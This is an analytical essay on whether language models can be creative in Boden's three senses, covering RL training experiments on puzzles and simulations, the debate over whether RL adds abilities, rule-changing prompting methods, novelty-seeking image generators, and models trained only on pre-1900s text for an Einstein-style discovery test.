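The team then tried a staged reward. For roughly the first 100 training steps, each program earned partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. Partial credit soon stopped helping, with hardly any programs fully correct, and the team switched to rewarding only perfect programs. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% succeeded. Then the success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved the whole problem family. The researchers call this grokking, a term for the abrupt improvement that some networks show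 after a long period of apparently useless training. They saw the same jump in a larger model from a different family.

The recipe does not always work. In a harder family, the program has to put colours at the front of the tape, but the language can add them only at the end, so the program has to cycle through the whole tape. Partial credit produced no fully correct programs in this family. Another experiment dropped partial credit and trained the model on other puzzles first. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared it for the BRRR type, but puzzles that treat the tape as a binary number did not, although the two kinds were about equally hard.

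In one answer to the BRRR puzzle, the untrained model already planned to build a finite state machine, a standard device that tracks how much of a sequence has been matched so far. But its program rejected any robot whose tape began with red, so it would have wrongly rejected RBRRR. In an answer from after training, the model's program correctly ignores leading reds and treats an unexpected blue halfway through a match as the possible start of a new one. These two answers suggest that, at least in this case, training taught the model to carry out a textbook strategy in a new programming language.

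### Bouncing balls, and why programs compose

DELTA tests Boden's three kinds mainly on simulations of bouncing balls. The model has to write a Python function that gives a ball's exact position at any moment as it bounces inside a polygon. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,000 simple scenes from each of six families: a spinning ball, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers, and several balls. Before training, the model solved almost none of the harder or combined scenes.

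| Test scenes | Programs that pass every test after RL |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Two trained skills together, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Special scenes with perfectly periodic motion (transformative) | Near 0% |

DELTA's exploratory results resemble OMEGA's, with gains that fade as difficulty rises, but its compositional results are far better. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to programs composing "structurally", whereas mathematical skills have to be combined "strategically". A simulation with gravity needs a formula for the ball's curved path, and one with a moving container needs a formula for where the walls are. A program for both can use the two formulas side by side and find when the ball meets the wall. The polynomial divisor problem has no such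 place to join the two skills, and the solver has to see that an idea about whole numbers also applies to polynomials.

This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. DELTA used a newer model and six times as many training problems, and it trained all six skills together. Finding out how much the structure of programs matters would require training the same model in the same way on both kinds of problem.

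The transformative scenes use special starting conditions that make the ball shuttle back and forth for ever. In one construction, the ball travels between an outer and an inner polygon with n sides each, and both rotate at the same speed ω. The motion repeats if

ω × t = k × 2π/n

where t is the time for one crossing and k is a whole number. With hexagons, this means that they turn by 60 degrees, or a multiple of that, during each crossing, so the ball always meets a wall at the same angle. The team thinks that the model fails because it would have to discover this regularity. I am not sure that it would. A program that handled every bounce correctly would get the periodic scenes right without anyone noticing that they were periodic. The failures might come instead from small errors that build up over many bounces, or from a layout the model had not practised.

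The DELTA team also tested leading models of the time without any training on these tasks. GPT-5 did best, but it solved none of the hardest Manufactoria families and only about 10% of the medium scenes with several balls. Models released since then seem to have no published scores on OMEGA or DELTA. Leading models have improved a great deal, so today's may not fail the same items.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only sharpen them?

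In OMEGA's matrix problems, RL made the model better at one tactic and apparently worse at using another that it already had. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RL can add new abilities or only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do before RL. If RL can't add new abilities, it is a poor way to teach a model anything that its earlier training did not contain.

The skeptics' best-known paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compares models before and after RL using pass@k. With one attempt, the trained models scored much higher. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

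RL can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and the second in 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 99% to 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could already have produced the trained model's solutions. The base model gave those solutions about as low a perplexity (a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict) as its own most typical ones, though this test covered only two competition problems. On one competition, the trained model also solved almost no problem that the base model could not. A model trained instead on a stronger model's written solutions (distillation) solved more problems at every k. So small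 models can learn to solve more problems, and the skeptics' claim is specifically about RL.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question. Among the models tested were the ProRL models, which NVIDIA researchers had trained with RL for unusually long and presented as evidence that RL extends the range of problems a model can solve. Several of those researchers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, but never solved 175 that the base model did. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model got 96% right on the first try, against 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzle types, the first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, which supports the claim that RL extends what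 a model can solve.

The large numbers of attempts cause a problem in mathematics, because a bad argument can end in the right number. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 attempts per question on the American competition AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random that many times would almost certainly be right at least once. Models do not guess at random, but luck probably favours the base models, because RL made the models' final answers less varied, and more varied answers are more likely to include the right one by chance. The results on code are more trustworthy, since it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on code. They also checked some of the mathematical reasoning by hand and found most of it sound.

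DELTA is the strongest evidence on the other side. If the base model failed 128 times on each of 100 test puzzles, that is 12,800 failures, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000. RL raised it to nearly 100% without any examples of correct solutions. The base model might have solved some puzzles with more tries, since 128 is far fewer than the 8,192 attempts that Wu and colleagues allowed, but RL still turned a model that was useless for these puzzles into a reliable one.

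The two sides also used different rewards, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The RL algorithm in most of these experiments, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at a problem and compares them with each other. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell out what follows. Attempt i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

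where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails and earns 0, every advantage is 0, and the problem teaches the model nothing. With partial credit, four failed programs might pass 2, 5, 5 and 8 of ten tests. The last one then has a positive advantage, and the model moves towards it. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards therefore give the model no signal on exactly the problems that are out of its reach.

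Cai and colleagues got around this by having a teacher model write solutions to 20 of the problems that a model could not solve, or could barely solve, in 256 attempts. They trained the model on these solutions and then applied ordinary RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 on competition-level mathematics was 9.8 points above the base models', while RL alone had lowered it by 0.5. This shows that the limit can be overcome, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that learning from a stronger model extends a model's range.

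The most recent study of this question, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found evidence for both sides. After RL training on mathematics, two models with 12 and 14 billion parameters did better on most mathematics tests when given one attempt but worse when given 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the larger model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. RL thus seems most likely to extend a model's range where the model starts out weak.

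They also examined which strategies the larger model used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers. On one coding question, all 16 of the base model's programs compared pairs of positions directly, whereas 11 of the trained model's used binary search, a much faster method. But a strategy that the base model uses one time in twenty would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time, and any model that can program has been trained on examples of binary search.

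Cheng and colleagues propose that a model first selects a strategy and then carries it out, and that RL mainly changes the selection. In their mathematical model, RL favours the strategies that worked on the training problems most similar to the new one and suppresses the rest. If none of the favoured strategies works on the new problem, the model fails, even if it would have solved the problem before RL. The mathematical model assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it cannot show that RL never adds one. But it would explain what happened on OMEGA's matrix problems. Gaussian elimination worked on every training problem, while looking for repeated rows would almost never have helped, so RL would have suppressed that strategy.

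## Whether a trained model can change the rules of its own space

The experiments with RL ask whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Transformational creativity requires a change to the rules themselves. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that language models cannot manage this while developers train them in the usual way. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a language model to follow the distribution of existing text.
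2. The model therefore produces what is likely under that distribution.
3. Likely text keeps to the rules that existing work follows.
4. Transformational creativity means changing or dropping one of those rules.

So a language model can combine and explore, but it cannot transform its own space. For example, a model that receives the words "I wrote a new poem this morning:" will continue with something close to what other people have written. On different grounds, *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) also describes generative models as mainly exploratory, because they move through coherent regions that the training data do not explicitly cover.

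Franceschelli and Musolesi allow that an unusual prompt can push a model far from existing work, and that another form of training might in theory let it "forget the learned rules in order to forge others". They thought the fine-tuning of the time worked against this because it steered models towards carefully designed answers and made their output less varied.

### Likely text can break rules

The third premise is the weakest, because training text includes more than valid items from some conceptual space. It also contains Kekulé's ring, Schoenberg's atonal music and many bad proposals to overturn physics. A model that matched this text perfectly would propose dropping a rule about as often as human writers do, so transformation would be rare, and good transformation rarer still, but not impossible. Franceschelli and Musolesi first write that language models are "unlikely to generate surprising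 products", and only later that transformation is out of reach.

Learning from examples does not confine a learner to the space of those examples either. Ord imagines scientists who measure a wavy curve along a line and find that it fits

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

Suppose a learner finds that its measurements fit the curve cos(√(x² + 400)). The 400 looks arbitrary, but replacing it with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), a pattern of circular ripples like those around a stone dropped in a pond. The measured curve is a slice through the ripples at y = 20, so the simplest explanation involves a dimension that never varied in the data. Infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve, so the learner needs a preference for simple ones. Ord suggested in 2024 that AI systems had only a limited ability to make such leaps.

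### Unusual prompts and other ways of sampling

The second premise assumes that the training distribution settles what the model will write. Under an unusual prompt it may not. If the training text follows a distribution p, the probability of a continuation x after a prompt z is

p(x | z) = p(z, x) / p(z)

If z could never occur in the training text, both terms on the right are zero and the fraction is undefined. Even a model that matched p perfectly could then continue z in any way. Its continuation depends on how the network generalises, as Bechara and colleagues found for image patches with no match in the training data.

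Franceschelli and Musolesi would credit the user with most of the surprise. A poem about a mathematical theory may surprise a reader, but the idea of putting mathematics into verse came from the user. This is fair when the prompt contains the new idea, but less convincing when the prompt only asks the model to question an assumption and lets it choose which one.

A model's behavior depends on how its output is sampled as well as on how it was trained. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), a base model matched an RL-trained model on tests of mathematics, code and science after a change in the sampling method alone. The method makes likely whole answers even more likely, as a low temperature does for single tokens, so it makes the model's output more typical.

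The method also has limits. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on a four-billion-parameter base model. The method raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On harder problems from the AIME competition, the method gave no consistent gain.

### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) undermines the first premise because the model is no longer rewarded for resembling human text. Researchers disagree about how far a model then moves from its starting point. The best evidence that it can move a long way comes from DELTA's puzzles.

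Reinforcement learning (RL) may not need to change a model much to improve its ordinary mathematics. Zhang and colleagues ran a base model and its RL-trained version side by side, and used the RL model's token only where the two models' first choices differed. They differed at about 4% of positions, but using the RL model's tokens there raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL model alone. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), RL corrected a small model's answers to 29 school mathematics problems, but the base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

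Answers that the base model almost never gives are harder to reach. According to the theory in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), if a base model is no better than random guessing at producing an answer, RL may need exponentially many steps to make that answer likely. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a variant of RL solved some AIME problems, though only three, that neither the base model nor a model trained with standard RL had solved. Both of those models assigned the solutions very low probability.

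Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of RL depends on whether the base model can perform each necessary skill separately and whether it ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts. In experiments with three small models, some versions had mastered every skill but did not improve because they never produced a complete solution during RL. After modest training on combining the skills, they improved substantially with RL.

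All these problems have fixed rules, so the experiments do not test whether a model would drop one. Whether RL could encourage a model to drop a rule depends on the scoring. Suppose a model has to propose structures for benzene. If the score depends only on how well a structure explains the data, the algorithm will reinforce a ring when the model proposes one. If the scoring program also rejects anything that is not an open chain, a ring will never earn a reward.

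### Agents that write their own tools

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) extend their argument to agents, which run a language model in a loop, let it use tools such as a search engine, and add the results to its next prompt. They distinguish functionalist creativity, which an observer can judge from the output, from ontological creativity, which depends on the process and on who or what is creating. They say agents have functionalist creativity, but only in its combinational and exploratory forms.

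Agents lack motivation of their own, intentions, and the ability to keep learning from experience, all of which ontological creativity requires. Continued learning matters most for changing rules. An agent can save notes and tools, but the model that reads them in the next session is unchanged. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) similarly treats open-ended intelligence as modifying the space it will later search.

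Ready-made tools reflect what people already know about a field, but some agents now write new ones. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that this could in theory transform a conceptual space. They doubt that it does so in practice, because the language model that writes the tools is still sampling from a model of human language.

This argument overlooks the agent's ability to test and select the tools its model writes. If one in 1,000 of those tools departs from accepted practice in a useful way, an agent that writes several thousand, runs them all and keeps those that work best will almost certainly have at least one such tool to choose from. The tools the agent returns then follow a different distribution from the tools its model writes, and the test results are information that no training text contained. But the agent still faces Boden's problem of evaluation, because it needs a test that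 can identify the unorthodox tool as useful.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also discuss a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 derived by spotting a pattern in simpler cases. They count this as extrapolation. They cite Zahavy's argument about Einstein and hold that language models can prove new theorems from established premises but cannot come up with original premises. On that view, even a very hard proof would not be evidence of transformation.

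It is not clear what would show that a model had changed the rules of its own space. Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing for transformational creativity an "open, and potentially unsolvable" problem. Psychologists have found in tests that people can extend a pattern into a dimension that the examples lack, as in Ord's ripples. But the designer of such a test has to specify the larger space first, and doing this for every field would itself take transformational creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi therefore expect the evidence to turn up unplanned, for instance when an agent invents a new style of art or a new kind of geometry.

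This seems too pessimistic, because a tester can use one of the many larger spaces from history instead of inventing one. The model must not have seen that space, however, and such a space is difficult to find when the model has read most of the web. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) calls transformational creativity understudied, so researchers have hardly begun to look for tests.

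### Instructing a model to change the rules

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, try to get transformation out of existing language models with no further training. They wrote a search procedure for each of Boden's three kinds. The combinational one borrows a mechanism from a distant problem, and the exploratory one repeatedly varies existing solutions. The transformational one separates a task's fixed requirements, H, from the assumptions that could change, R. It then uses the language model for each of five steps:

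1. List the assumptions in R.
2. Propose five changes to them, such as removing, relaxing, inverting or replacing one.
3. Reject any change that alters the goal, removes the core difficulty, or opens up no new solutions.
4. Restate the problem under the new assumptions, R′.
5. Search for solutions that satisfy both H and R′.

One of three tasks is to design a traffic policy that minimises the average delay at a one-lane bridge. The fixed requirements are that nothing is built and that cars cross in only one direction at a time. Conventional policies switch direction on a timer, when a queue empties, or after a set number of cars. In the published example, the transformational procedure treats drivers as players in a game and bases the schedule on a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver can gain by changing strategy alone. The other two tasks are to design an electricity tariff that lowers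 peak demand without cutting off medical equipment, and a programme that brings separate groups in a community together.

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani compared their procedures with four general ways of using a language model, all with GPT-4o. Chain of Thought makes the model reason step by step, Tree of Thoughts explores several branches of reasoning and keeps the best, and Enhanced Graph of Thoughts can also merge branches. Each method produced ten solutions per task. Ten PhD students rated the solutions for novelty and usefulness, and the table gives the average of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

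| Method | Bridge | Electricity | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Chain of Thought | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Enhanced Graph of Thoughts | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Combinational procedure | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Exploratory procedure | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Transformational procedure | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The transformational procedure came first on two tasks, but it led the best rival by only 0.03 on the bridge task and 0.06 on the electricity task, with ten solutions each. On the community task, two newer models, GPT-5 (0.64) and DeepSeek V3.1 (0.72), beat every method in the table with a single prompt. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also ranked the transformational procedure first on the bridge and electricity tasks, but Gemini's novelty scores correlated only weakly with the students' (0.22 across methods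 and tasks).

The procedure did worse on HypoArena, a benchmark in which models propose explanations for scientific puzzles, such as why shoppers return so many holiday purchases. On 100 of these tasks with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, it ranked sixth of seven methods, winning 17% of its pairwise comparisons against 33% for the exploratory procedure. It also used about 50 times as much text as plain prompting. With another small model it came last. Still, the language model used as a judge chose its answers over those of a version without the rule change 54% of the time, so changing the rules may have helped a little.

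Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani examined the 12 worst failures in which the procedure had changed a rule. The change was poor in five cases and reasonable in the other seven, but in those seven the model did not turn it into a good hypothesis. In a task about ant diversity, the model relaxed an assumption, but its final answer ignored the change and blamed gaps in the data. This is like accepting Einstein's axioms but still using p = mv for momentum. When the researchers made the model work out one consequence of the new assumption first, it proposed that diversity depends on how early ants colonised a region, and the answer's average rank improved from 7 to 2.5.

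### Whether choosing a rule to drop is enough

Wiggins treats transformation as exploration among sets of rules, and the procedure formally qualifies because it searches for an R′ to replace R. But Wiggins also wanted R to come from the field, not the creator. Here the language model writes R, changes it, and then judges whether the change opens up anything new. Traffic engineers have no rule against game theory, so the bridge solution looks more like a combination of two familiar subjects than a transformation. The solution may not be a good one either, since drivers who each minimise their own delay do not necessarily minimise the average delay.

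Being able to state a rule doesn't seem to make it too easy to drop, since Kekulé could presumably have said that chemists drew organic molecules as chains. A more serious limitation is that the procedure can only change assumptions that the model lists. Boden thought that people mostly follow the rules of a style without being able to state them. A model may likewise follow rules that it never lists, and those may well be the ones most worth changing.

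### Pictures unlike the usual ones

Image researchers have mostly had the more modest aim of producing pictures that differ from a model's typical output. Creative Adversarial Networks, which Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues introduced in 2017, are an early example. They build on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In the 2017 version, the first network scores best when the second classifies a picture as art but cannot identify its style. With 25 known styles, the second network would ideally give each a 4% probability. Such a picture would fit none of the existing styles, but it would not necessarily start a new one.

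In 2021 Terence Broad and colleagues surveyed such techniques under the name "active divergence". Some train a model on conflicting sets of images, and others alter the inside of a network after training. These techniques can change which pictures a model can make, not only which of its possible pictures come out. But an artist usually chooses the alteration and decides which results to keep, much as a person did with Karl Sims's program.

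Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, tries to automate that judgement. A diffusion model, the Creator, makes an image, and a second network, the Appraiser, tries to predict or match it. The Appraiser then trains briefly on that one image and tries again. The Creator's reward is

R = L₀ − L_T

where L₀ is the Appraiser's error at first sight and L_T is its error after T training steps. A familiar image earns little because L₀ is already low. Random noise earns little because the Appraiser cannot learn it, although for small images Ren had to add further terms to make sure of this. The best images are strange at first but quick to learn.

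With a Creator trained on handwritten digits, the method produced coherent symbols, which at the strongest setting no longer matched any digit. A simpler method that only pushed images away from the known digits made them unfamiliar but no easier to learn.

Ren then applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, adjusting only the numbers that encode the prompt and leaving the model's parameters unchanged. From "a photo of a lion", the method made a lion in the form of autumn leaves. For each of 20 prompts, Ren generated 1,000 ordinary images and measured how far each new image was from the nearest of them. At one setting, the new images were typically 4.6 times as far away as ordinary images were from each other. But a separate model could still recognise the subject in only 27% of the new images, and the 4.6 figure covers only those.

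At a milder setting, 62% of the images were recognisable and their distance was 0.41. Turning down a standard control that makes the generator follow its prompt did about as well, with 64% recognisable and a distance of 0.47, but those images looked blurry and washed out. No people judged the images.

Ren's abstract describes the results as going beyond what the base model can generate, but a thousand samples show only that such images are untypical for that prompt. The base model might well produce something similar from a more specific prompt, such as one for a lion made of leaves. Ren writes that the outputs explore an existing space because the Creator is frozen, and does not claim that the method is transformational. The method also resets the Appraiser before each image, so no picture can change what the Appraiser later rates as strange. Ren suggests giving the Appraiser a memory, which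 would be closer to Boden's view that a new style needs new standards of value.

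## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

A tester can pick a discovery that changed a field's rules, train a model only on text from before it, give the model the facts known at the time, and check whether it reaches the discovery. The cutoff keeps the answer out of the training text. Textbooks of the period also state the old rules, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the discovery was already possible under those rules.

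Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

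General relativity is a good target because it dropped a rule that physicists had followed since Newton, that gravity is a force between bodies in flat space. In Einstein's theory, a freely falling body feels no force and follows the straightest possible path through a spacetime that matter has curved.

The choice of year matters, though. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper by a researcher at Hassabis's company, goes through the history. In 1907, while writing a review article on relativity, Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and he put it in the article. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore have read it, but would still have to work out that gravity is curvature, which Einstein realised in 1912, and then find the equations. A cutoff of 1900 would be a much harder test, since it also excludes special relativity.

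### Three models with historical cutoffs

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running the test. GPT-1900, from his Machina Mirabilis project, was trained on text published before 1900 and then on more physics texts of the period. He then used RL to train the model to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, according to his page for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough, no matter how bright it is.

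Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on a feature in *Nature*. Hla prompted the model with the photoelectric effect and with Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in an elevator, which led to general relativity. On the photoelectric effect, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the light quantum Einstein proposed in 1905. But it did not develop the idea, and in most cases it failed. Its answers sounded like physics but mostly imitated the phrasing of old texts without connecting the phenomena.

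Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. In *Introducing talkie*, they suggest testing these models on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but the experiments they report are more modest.

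In one test, models trained only on text from before Python existed had to write short programs in the language, which dates from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Each model had 100 attempts per problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. The most interesting one undoes a cipher that moves every letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt included the encoding program, and the model changed a plus sign to a minus sign. That suggests the model had some grasp of inverses, but the prompt had supplied the rules of the new conceptual space.

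The third model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff of 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained on 54 billion tokens and mentions the Einstein test as a possible use, but the paper's experiments test general ability and whether the cutoff holds. The researchers gave several models the same school science questions, on which guessing would get about 25%.

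| Model | Text ends | Parameters | School science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

### Leakage

Text from after the cutoff is hard to keep out. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serials that began before 1913. The library catalogue dated these by the first year of the series, so later volumes passed the filter. Old books also come with modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps. Levine and colleagues filtered Talkie's text for anachronistic phrases, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. On the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes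 that his standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, so he also trained a cleaner version.

Fine-tuning can also bring in modern ideas, because developers usually use a current model to write or grade the example answers. Levine and colleagues used Claude models for part of this work, and an earlier version of Talkie wrote in listicles after fine-tuning. GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern models had written freely, whereas Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a source document printed before 1913, plus common words such as "the".

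One way to check a cutoff is to measure how much later events surprise the model:

surprise = −log₂ P(description of the event) / length of the description in bytes

Luo and colleagues calculated this figure for 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. For the historical models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern model it was flat. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for Talkie using nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*.

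Tests on a model can fail to reveal that its training data includes text from after the cutoff date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Alex Liu (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese books meant to date from before 1840. The first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, and so assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After a thorough cleaning, the new model's surprise, measured relative to a modern model, was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820. But the surprise began rising before 1840, because the main court chronicles in the corpus stop in 1820. Liu then searched the cleaned corpus for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used, and found material that none of the tests on the model had revealed, including at least four books that seemed to date from after 1840 and a medical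 classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Luo and colleagues also asked each model directly whether it knew of 1,744 of the events, what each one was and when it happened. Another language model marked the answers. Talkie's answers showed real knowledge of 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20% before the cutoff and 0.6%, or about seven events, after it.

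The low figures for later events are partly due to the model's poor recall. If TypewriterLM recalls only a fifth of the events it is supposed to know, it would presumably recall no more than a fifth of any that leaked in, so roughly 3% of the later events may have been in its training text. The estimate is crude, and some of the seven answers may have been lucky guesses based on the question. In a discovery test, the average matters less than whether the particular discovery leaked. A single encyclopaedia article on relativity could spoil the Einstein test while hardly changing these numbers, so a tester should also search the training text for the terms and equations of the target theory.

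### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a strong modern model to answer as if it were 1911 would be much cheaper than training a model only on older text. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on three models. When a question asked directly about an event after the supposed cutoff, the models answered as instructed 65–81% of the time. The rate was only 39–62% when a later event affected the answer but the question didn't mention it. For example, a model told that it is 2019 might be asked whether the 2020 Olympics will open on schedule.

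Asking the models to think step by step often lowered their scores. GPT-4o's score on the indirect questions fell from 51% to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up more facts from after the cutoff. Making the models restate the cutoff and recall relevant earlier facts helped, but the best score on these questions was still only 71%. An instruction to observe a cutoff doesn't change a model's parameters, which still reflect everything it read in training. Almost all the physics a modern model has learned is connected to relativity in some way, so the Einstein test would depend on the indirect knowledge that models suppress least well.

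A tester could also disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. Three of the five cases came from history. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in only 48%, about what guessing would give, when every name was replaced. Disguise can therefore remove the help of memory in some cases, but it failed for special relativity, the theory that people most want to use. The model got that case right every time under all conditions, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory whatever symbols are used.

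### What a failure would show

The historical models have failed so far, but they are weak. Talkie gets 44% of the school science questions wrong. Its training text is less than a twentieth the size of OLMo 3's, and much of it is damaged by errors from computer transcription of old print. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on computer transcriptions achieves 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts.

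The text may also lack the necessary mathematics. All three models learned mainly from English, and 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from one collection of Harvard library books. Einstein needed the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had developed in German and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had extended in Italian and French.

A good control for a historical model would be a model of the same size and design trained on modern text. Levine and colleagues built one for Talkie and found that the modern model did better on most tests, although removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the gap. Nobody seems to have used such a control in a discovery test. If the modern model could not explain general relativity after training on many accounts of it, the historical model's failure to invent the theory would not be evidence either way about transformational creativity.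 The control would be imperfect because modern text also differs in quality and subject, and Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

Failures by larger models should be more informative. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far weaker than today's leading models, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train one comparable to them.

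### What a success would show

If leakage could be ruled out, a success would be much more informative than a failure. It would show that a model trained on text that follows one set of rules can arrive at another, which would contradict Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument that training on existing text keeps a model inside existing rules. The theory would be only P-creative, since Einstein developed it first, but P-creativity was what Boden wanted to explain. A success would be weaker evidence for Hassabis's conclusion about AGI, because a system could be very good at theoretical physics and still lack other human abilities.

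How much credit the model deserved would depend on the prompt. The elevator thought experiment already compares acceleration with gravity, so a model that is given it and answers that the two are equivalent has mostly completed someone else's reasoning. Even a list of puzzling observations is a hint, because it narrows the thousands of facts known in 1900 to those that would turn out to matter. A stricter test would give the model a large, ordinary collection of physics texts from the period and let it choose what to question.

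The number of attempts also matters. If a model writes 10,000 answers and a physicist who has read Einstein picks the one that mentions separate pulses of light, the physicist has done the evaluating. The model would need a way to choose that answer itself, without a judge who already knows about the discovery.

A fixed historical target can also be unfair. Hendrik Lorentz's 1904 theory used the same transformation formulas as Einstein's special relativity but kept the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. If the answer key is Einstein's paper, a model that proposed something like Lorentz's theory, or an equally good theory that nobody has thought of, would be marked wrong. A model might also fail on general relativity and succeed on continental drift, so testing it on several discoveries from different fields would give much better evidence than testing it on one.

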